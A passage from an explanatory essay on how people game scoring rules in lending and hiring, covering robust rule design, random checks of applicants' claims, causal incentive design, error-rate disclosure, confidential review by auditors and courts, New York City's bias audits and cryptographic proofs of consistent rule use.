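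In the model, the cost of changing a behaviour is the payment for each action divided by the number of extra actions it produces. By this measure, an outgoing call cost about 14 times as much to add as an outgoing text. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, and people who considered themselves good with technology found it 9 percent easier on average than the others. Behaviours that were hard to change tended to be hard for everyone, while people differed widely on the easy ones. Gaming would therefore distort the easy features most.

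The researchers then built two rules for each characteristic, an ordinary one fitted to normal phone use and a robust one that allowed for the estimated gaming. They limited each rule to three features so that participants could understand it. To reward high earners, both rules started at about $3 and then added or subtracted the following amounts for a week's phone use:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule, cents each | Robust rule, cents each |
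|---|---|---|
| Call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Text received | +0.07 | not used |
| Text sent or received in the evening | not used | −0.12 |

High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. Since people can easily change how many texts they send, the robust rule gives this feature about a quarter of its ordinary weight. It keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change.

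In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied which rule set the payment and whether participants saw it. Participants who saw the rule got the formula in plain words, such as 1 shilling less for every 10 texts, and sliders to calculate how much they would earn by behaving differently. Once participants had seen the rule for a characteristic, they were never given a hidden rule for that characteristic.

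Among participants who didn't see the rule, 61 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the characteristics went in the direction that lowered the payment. When participants saw the rule, 75 percent went in the direction that raised it. Many of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the overall pattern fits the idea that people try to game a hidden rule and often guess wrong about what it rewards.

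### How well the robust rules worked

The researchers judged each rule by the typical gap between what a participant received and what someone with her real characteristics should have received. These are the results for all characteristics together:

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use, no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
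| Reward offered, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

As expected, the robust rule is slightly worse on ungamed data. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent, but replacing a hidden ordinary rule with a disclosed robust one would raise error by only 9.3 percent, from $3.78 to $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues emphasise this comparison. Measured against a hidden robust rule, disclosure raises error by about 11 percent, so robust design roughly halves the increase in error from disclosure.

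Among rules that participants saw, the robust ones had 11 percent lower error than the ordinary ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was smaller ($3.48 against $3.68) and could easily be due to chance.

These percentages may not carry over to credit scores. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income and intelligence, so for those two characteristics a flat payment would have done almost as well even before anyone gamed the rule. Phone use predicted some other characteristics much better, such as an index of how active people were on their phones. Participants could also send more texts within minutes, whereas most of what goes into a credit score takes longer to change. But a loan is worth far more than a few dollars, so borrowers have more reason to try gaming the score.

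The model was better at ranking the rules than at predicting how much people would game. It predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary rule's error to $7.78, but the error rose only to $4.64. For the disclosed robust rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly because the rule avoids features that are prone to gaming, so it may not need exact estimates of how hard each feature is to game.

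Paying people to change their behaviour is expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, most of them online workers, to guess how strongly Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the costs estimated in the experiment. In simulations, a robust rule for income based on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement, but a similar rule for intelligence achieved none.

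Loan applicants may also apply only once, whereas the participants took part for weeks. In an updated appendix to the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) keep one randomly chosen week of payments per person and estimate the costs again. Averaged over many random draws, the results are almost identical to the originals. The estimates from any single draw are noisier, so a lender would need many applicants.

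Measuring costs this way doesn't require disclosing the rule. Björkegren and colleagues noted in the 2020 version that participants learn which features the researchers can measure, but not which ones the rule uses or how much weight it gives them. A lender could therefore estimate what it would lose by publishing its rule before deciding whether to publish, which is useful because it can't take the rule back afterwards.

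A simpler approach is to drop every feature that is easy to change, much as SCHUFA's new score relies heavily on criteria that take years to improve. In simulations for the Kenyan data, this reduced gaming but discarded useful information, and sometimes left no feature predictive enough to use. The robust rules did better by keeping easily changed features but giving them low weight.

Estimates of how hard each feature is to game can also go out of date. The Kenyan researchers collected their data in 2019 and early 2020, before people could ask a chatbot how to respond to a formula. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) studies applicants who ask a language model how to divide their effort among the features of a published rule. If many people get the same good advice, they may game more than the old estimates predict, but also more evenly, which would distort the ranking less.

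### Checking what applicants say

Lowering a feature's weight does little to prevent lying, because an applicant who invents her savings can claim as much as the rule requires. The lender can make lying riskier by checking a random sample of claims.

Suppose a lie costs nothing, approval is worth 20 units, and the lender checks a share p of applicants. A liar who gets caught loses the loan and pays a penalty F. Lying pays if

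20(1 − p) > pF.

To deter lying, the penalty must be at least 60 units if the lender checks a quarter of applicants, and at least 180 if it checks one in ten. When the only penalty is losing the loan, applicants gain by lying unless the lender checks everybody. Random checks therefore require a further penalty, such as exclusion from future loans, though exclusion will do little to deter people who don't expect to apply again.

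The lender can save money by checking only claims that change its decision. If an applicant would pass without counting her savings, it doesn't matter whether she exaggerated them. But checking only people just above the cutoff would be a mistake, because a liar who knew this could claim more to avoid the check.

Honest borrowers fare much better under this scheme than under a higher cutoff. The borrower who starts with 64 loses 10 units if the lender raises the cutoff to 68, but normally loses nothing if it keeps the cutoff at 60 and checks a quarter of applicants. Even if 2 percent of checks wrongly find an honest person guilty and the penalty is 60, her average loss is only 0.4 units. But the few people wrongly found guilty lose 80 units each, so the lender would need a good way to hear appeals. Checks can also make applicants pay for proof, as happened to the consumer who had to buy a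 certificate of his address.

People may also learn how the checks work. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of fish vendors in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish sometimes helped vendors learn how inspectors operated and evade the ban more effectively. Publishing the share of claims that the lender checks doesn't help people evade the checks, as long as nobody can predict whose claims it will check.

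Checks do not prevent gaming that involves no lie. If a borrower opens a second credit card to lower her credit utilisation, every document she submits will be genuine.

### Rewarding changes that make people better qualified

All these remedies treat applicants' responses to the scoring rule as a problem. But if a rule rewards changes that really improve people's qualifications, the decision-maker has a reason to publish it.

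Shavit and colleagues summarise a model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which a decision-maker wants people to put their effort into the right activity but sees only the results. Suppose a school grades students on an exam and on homework. An hour of studying adds 3 points to the exam mark and 2 to the homework mark, while an hour of copying from friends adds 4 points to homework and none to the exam. Studying raises the overall grade more than copying does only if the exam counts for more than 40 percent of it. The school can then publish the weights without worrying that students will copy.

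Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if any rule that never lowers a student's score for better marks can get students to divide their effort in a certain way, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too. This is encouraging for easily published rules like SCHUFA's points table. But their model assumes that all students start from the same place and that the school already knows how an hour of each activity affects the marks. A weighted sum also can't help when the wrong activity raises every mark faster than the right one, as memorising leaked answers might.

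*Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) examines how much a rule improves people's true outcomes when it rewards only a sign of being qualified and people have limited effort. They put most of their effort into what makes them qualified if it strongly influences the sign. If it has little influence, they put nearly all their effort into the sign itself, and their true outcomes hardly change. An employer that rewards a portfolio of finished programs will get better programmers if building skill is the main way to fill a portfolio, but not if applicants can easily buy the programs.

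### Why past records can't identify the right rule

A lender with only historical data usually can't tell which of its features work like this. Suppose half of its past borrowers had savings, and 90 percent of those borrowers repaid, compared with 60 percent of the others. Saving may help people repay, or careful people may be more likely both to save and to repay. The records fit either explanation, as with the programmers' open-source contributions.

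Now the lender publishes a rule that rewards savings, and everybody starts to save. If saving helps people repay, the share of borrowers who repay rises from 75 to 90 percent. If it doesn't, the share stays at 75 percent, but the lender expects 90 percent because everyone looks like a good borrower. The lender finds out whether saving helps only after it has made the loans.

According to Shavit and colleagues, Miller and colleagues proved that anyone with a general method for finding rules that improve people's outcomes could use it to work out which of several linked features cause which. Designing the right incentives is therefore at least as hard as working out cause and effect, which is very hard to do from observational records alone. The proof doesn't rule out success in easy cases, where the lender has other evidence about cause and effect, such as knowing that paying off debt leaves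 a borrower with less to repay.

Shavit and colleagues propose getting around the problem by publishing different rules for different groups and observing the results. Suppose a lender divides its applicants at random and rewards savings in one group, a budgeting course in another and extra credit cards in a third, with the same weight on each. Compared with repayment among applicants who get no such reward, repayment is 3 percentage points higher in the savings group, 4 points higher in the course group and no different in the credit card group. In Shavit and colleagues' model, an applicant's response is proportional to the weight, so the lender can use these three results to calculate the effect of any combination of these weights.

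The lender also has to limit the total size of the weights, because otherwise it could always get a bigger response by raising them. Shavit and colleagues cap the sum of the squared weights at 1. The best weights are then proportional to the measured effects, here 0.6 on savings, 0.8 on the course and 0 on cards. The expected gain is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 percentage points, more than the lender would get by rewarding only savings or only the course.

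The lender measures what people do when they have a reason to save, including any gaming, and how repayment changes as a result, so it doesn't need to know why saving helps. This also protects it from being misled by features whose real causes it can't see. If careful people tend to take the course but the course teaches nothing, rewarding it will leave repayment unchanged, and the lender will give it no weight.

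However, the rule that improves repayment most is not always the one that predicts it best. A past default may strongly predict whether someone will repay, but nobody can undo it, so a lender that cared only about improvement would ignore it. Shavit and colleagues show that a decision-maker may be unable to use the same rule to improve outcomes, predict accurately and learn the true causes. A lender would probably want to give points both for a clean record and for things people can still do.

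The method assumes that effects are additive and that the decision-maker eventually sees everyone's outcome. A lender would therefore have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse, or limit its conclusions to those it accepts. It would also have to wait until the loans fell due, and keep the groups from comparing their rules until then. Applicants in the third group might reasonably object to having spent money on credit cards for a test.

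A lender that can't run such a trial can use weaker evidence. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that market prices can indicate manipulation costs. For example, the fee for renting a place on a stranger's credit card account puts a rough upper limit on what it costs to acquire a long credit history. The lender can also compare how borrowers behaved before and after a past rule change, though other things may have changed at the same time. Björkegren and colleagues' own method also works for a rule already in use, but only if the lender has varied the weights at random, which few lenders are likely to have done.

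## Disclosure to auditors, regulators and courts

A decision-maker that can't design a scoring rule that is safe to publish can still show the rule to someone who has no use for a higher score. Detroit Edison offered to do this with its aptitude tests. Similarly, police applying for a search warrant tell a magistrate why they suspect someone, and the suspect doesn't find out in time to move the evidence.

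A lender, employer or school can show auditors, regulators and judges the weights, the cutoff and the features that applicants could manipulate. It can tell applicants only what they can't easily use to game the score, perhaps with a short list of reasons. This works only if the reviewers keep the scoring rule confidential and actually examine it.

### Why claims about gaming need checking

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) describe scoring as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who can't see how well the job is done. They treat lenders and employers as agents of the public because the law gives them duties to the public, such as not discriminating. Many companies would reject that description, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a company's interests differ from the public's and outsiders can't see how it built its rule.

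Such a company may spend less on its rule, or correct only the mistakes that people notice. An employer with plenty of good candidates loses little if its program rejects some of them, so it has little reason to check whether most of the ones it rejects are women. It then has a reason to keep the program secret, because secrecy hides careless work. It will cite gaming or trade secrets as its reason, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the worry is real.

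Cofone and Strandburg would start with error rates, meaning how often the rule rejects qualified people and accepts unqualified ones. These figures help outsiders judge a claim about gaming, and applicants can't use them to raise their scores.

A rule that makes few mistakes of either kind usually relies on strong proxies that are hard to fake, such as grades in software engineering courses. An exception is entering a gang's secret hideout, which is an almost perfect sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

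A rule that produces many false positives and many false negatives has little accuracy to protect, so Cofone and Strandburg see no good reason to keep it secret. In the difficult cases in between, gaming can do real damage, and they accept that secrecy is sometimes best for society. They would consider whom the mistakes harm.

### What error rates for two groups would trigger

Suppose an employer checks its screening program by having recruiters interview 1,000 men and 1,000 women, whatever the program thought of them.

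| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 600 | 600 |
| Qualified, but the program rejects them | 60 (10% of the qualified) | 120 (20% of the qualified) |
| Unqualified, but the program accepts them | 100 (25% of the unqualified) | 40 (10% of the unqualified) |
| All mistakes | 160 (16%) | 160 (16%) |

If the employer published only the program's accuracy, it would report 84 percent for both men and women. The separate rates show that the program rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. Cofone and Strandburg describe the same pattern in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. Its overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

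Under the proposal, the table would create a presumption against the employer, which would then have to justify the pattern. Some imbalances are easy to justify. Refusing food aid to a family that needs it is probably worse than giving it to one that doesn't, so a benefits agency may reasonably prefer the second mistake. But the employer can't use that kind of argument to justify mistakes that favour men.

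Without a good explanation, the employer would have to disclose more, in stages. It might first disclose where its training data came from and what the program tries to predict, then the features and weights if those answers raised further doubts. It could show a reviewer any details that applicants might use to game the program. Its worry about gaming would also look odd, since it already accepts a quarter of the unqualified men.

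A gap in error rates doesn't prove that a rule is biased. Suppose a lender's score sorts two groups of people into an upper and a lower band. In both groups, 90 percent of people in the upper band would repay, as would 40 percent in the lower band. The lender accepts only the upper band, which contains 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. In the first group it therefore refuses 16 percent of the people who would repay, and in the second, 40 percent, even though each band's repayment rate is the same for both groups. Cofone and Strandburg call gaps between groups "highly suggestive" of a principal-agent problem, which seems too strong. But they want a gap only to prompt questions, and this lender could answer by showing the repayment rates in each band.

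A bigger difficulty is that decision-makers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, as the employer did. If a company can't produce error rates, they would count that against it and use each group's acceptance rate instead.

The company also produces the figures itself. If the recruiters who decide who is "qualified" share the program's bias, the table won't show it. By Campbell's law, companies will have more reason to choose flattering test data once the figures can trigger an investigation. Cofone and Strandburg would also make companies publish their methods, which helps, but someone still has to read them critically.

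They also argue that if the two kinds of mistakes are balanced, there is no general reason to expect more gaming than error correction after disclosure, but this doesn't follow. Among the women in the table, most of the program's mistakes are wrongful rejections, yet 360 of the 480 women it rejects are unqualified. If all 480 were equally likely to get accepted after disclosure, three quarters of the newly accepted women would be unqualified. The split between qualified and unqualified is probably more even among those who only just miss the cutoff, and they have the most reason to respond to disclosure. An auditor, regulator or court could therefore ask an employer that worries about gaming how many of the applicants who narrowly missed its cutoff were qualified.

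### A more sympathetic view of secrecy

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) takes decision-makers' worries more seriously. It describes a contest in which each side responds to the other. Applicants avoid the scoring system, change their behaviour, lie, or flood the system with misleading data. Decision-makers collect more data, revise the rule often, rely on features that are hard to change, or keep the rule secret. The paper treats secrecy as an ordinary countermove rather than a sign that the decision-maker has something to hide.

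Bambauer and Zarsky think gaming usually makes decisions less accurate. It also tends to benefit people with the money, education and time to study the rules, and to harm those who don't game, including people who consider it dishonest. They complain that European law balances transparency against trade secrets but rarely considers gaming. The later Dun & Bradstreet judgment doesn't mention gaming, which supports their complaint.

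Bambauer and Zarsky also see value in gaming, since it gives people some control over how others judge them and can be a protest against a bad rule. Companies' efforts to prevent gaming can also harm people. A lender that relies more on postcodes because they are hard to change may shift its mistakes onto people in poor neighbourhoods. Bambauer and Zarsky don't rank autonomy, accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and they make only modest policy recommendations.

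Bambauer and Zarsky disagree with Cofone and Strandburg partly over what counts as gaming. They define gaming as deliberately changing a score without changing the quality it is meant to measure. They would say a woman who removed the lines of her CV that Amazon's program marked down was gaming, while Cofone and Strandburg would call it error correction. Bambauer and Zarsky acknowledge that gaming can correct errors but think it rarely does.

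More importantly, Bambauer and Zarsky set discrimination aside and assume that decision-makers use legal and ethical proxies, while Cofone and Strandburg start from the possibility that they don't. Error rates give outsiders some evidence about which assumption fits a particular company.

### Confidential review by courts and outside experts

Courts already have ways to examine a company's secrets without making them public. Under a protective order, the company shows its rule to the other side's lawyers or experts, who may not pass it on. In an in-camera review, only the judge sees it. Cofone and Strandburg point out that both can keep a rule from people who would game it as well as from competitors.

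European court procedures are less suited to preventing gaming. In disputes over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets a court limit who sees a document, but those allowed to see it must include at least one person from each side. That makes sense between two companies, but if a court used the same procedure for a refused loan, one of those people could be the applicant, who has the most to gain from learning the scoring rule. A data protection authority is a better reviewer in this respect because it can demand all the information it needs from a company, and its staff have a legal duty of secrecy.

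Cofone and Strandburg give no figures on how often confidential review uncovers a bad rule or how often secrets leak, so it is hard to say how well it works. It can also be slow. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union was still deciding what explanation the company owed CK more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled against the company. That much effort may be justified for a rule that affects millions of people, but hardly every time someone is refused a €10 phone contract.

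Companies can also let outsiders inspect a scoring rule under a confidentiality agreement, without a lawsuit. They might limit which researchers get access and which tests those researchers can run. The reviewers need to understand both the scoring software and the field where the company uses it, and few people know both machine learning and lending well.

Reviewers also have their own interests. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. SCHUFA's business customers saw its new score early, but as lenders they mainly wanted to know how well it predicted defaults. Cofone and Strandburg suggest paying attention to who funds auditors, and perhaps giving unions and other representatives a legal duty of loyalty to the people they represent. They admit that no choice of reviewer removes the problem completely.

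### New York City's bias audits

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, is a large practical test of outside review. It requires independent bias audits every year, and employers must publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using a hiring tool, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* adds that applicants can ask for an alternative assessment method.

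In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The city agency had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency also did little to look for violations on its own and did not examine the bias audits properly. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

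These findings show that the city enforced the law poorly, but there is also reason to doubt how useful the audits are when employers comply. Under the city's rules, auditors compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, which doesn't require knowing who was qualified. The program in the table accepts 640 men and 520 women, so its selection rate for women is 81 percent of its rate for men. A traditional American rule of thumb treats anything below 80 percent as a warning sign. The program would just pass, although it rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men.

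Selection rates are easy to calculate and still much better than nothing, but an employer can fully comply with the law without finding out whether its tool picks the right people.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Even a careful auditor can't be sure a company will use the rule it showed her. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll et al., 2017) proposes using cryptography to solve this.

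Before making any decisions, the lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the rule and a long random key. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the lender can't later claim to have committed to a different rule. The key matters most for simple rules. The made-up lender's rule at the start has only four unknown numbers, so if the string were calculated without a key, an outsider could try every plausible combination until one produced it.

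The lender then gives each applicant a zero-knowledge proof, which lets her computer verify that the rule in the envelope, applied to her data, gives the result she received. The proof reveals nothing else about the rule. She can also check that the lender used the right data. A court or regulator can later open the envelope and examine the rule itself.

The method would catch a lender that quietly used a stricter rule for some applicants or swapped in a more presentable rule after someone complained. It would also help with lotteries, such as Geary and Gouk's random choice between scoring rules. The lender could commit to a secret number in advance, then combine it with a public number that nobody could have predicted, so it couldn't influence the draw.

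But the proofs will all be valid even if a lender applies a bad rule, as long as it applies the same rule to everyone. They don't show that the data are true or that the features predict repayment, so they can supplement an audit but not replace one. They also take more computing power as rules become more complicated, so they are much easier to produce for a points table than for a large machine-learning model.

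### What a reviewer can't do for an applicant

Even if an honest auditor finds the employer's program acceptable, a woman it rejected still doesn't know whether it misread her CV, or what she could do before applying again. If the auditor publishes the error rates in the table, she learns that one in four rejected women was qualified, but not whether she was one of them.

The main objection to relying on reviewers is that the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, and nobody can do that with only a certificate that the rule is sound on average. Van den Boom's *The right to game AI-systems* goes further and argues that in areas such as insurance and welfare, gaming is itself a legitimate way to contest decisions. That may be fair when the rule is bad, but when the rule is good, honest applicants can lose their places to people who game it.

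An institution can give applicants principal reasons or a counterfactual explanation and show a reviewer the whole rule. This is better than either disclosure alone because the reviewer can also check the explanations. With the rule and a sample of the letters sent to applicants, a reviewer can tell whether a lender named the real reasons or picked advice that suits its profits, which an applicant can't do.

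Disclosure to a reviewer doesn't remove the conflict between explaining a score and preventing gaming. To contest a decision or improve, an applicant needs to know about the features she can change or correct, and those are often the ones that people can game. Applicants can also still compare their explanations to work out the rule. The reviewer mainly lets the lender withhold information that the public would otherwise need to check the lender's work, such as the full set of weights or how the lender chooses which claims to verify.

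A reviewer could also answer some individual questions. Suppose an applicant says that a missed payment on her record isn't hers. A regulator with access to the rule could run it on her data without that entry and tell her only whether she would have got the loan. She would learn whether the dispute is worth pursuing but almost nothing about the weights. But if she wanted to know how to improve her score, the regulator would have to tell her what to change, and she could use that answer to game the score just as if the lender had given it.
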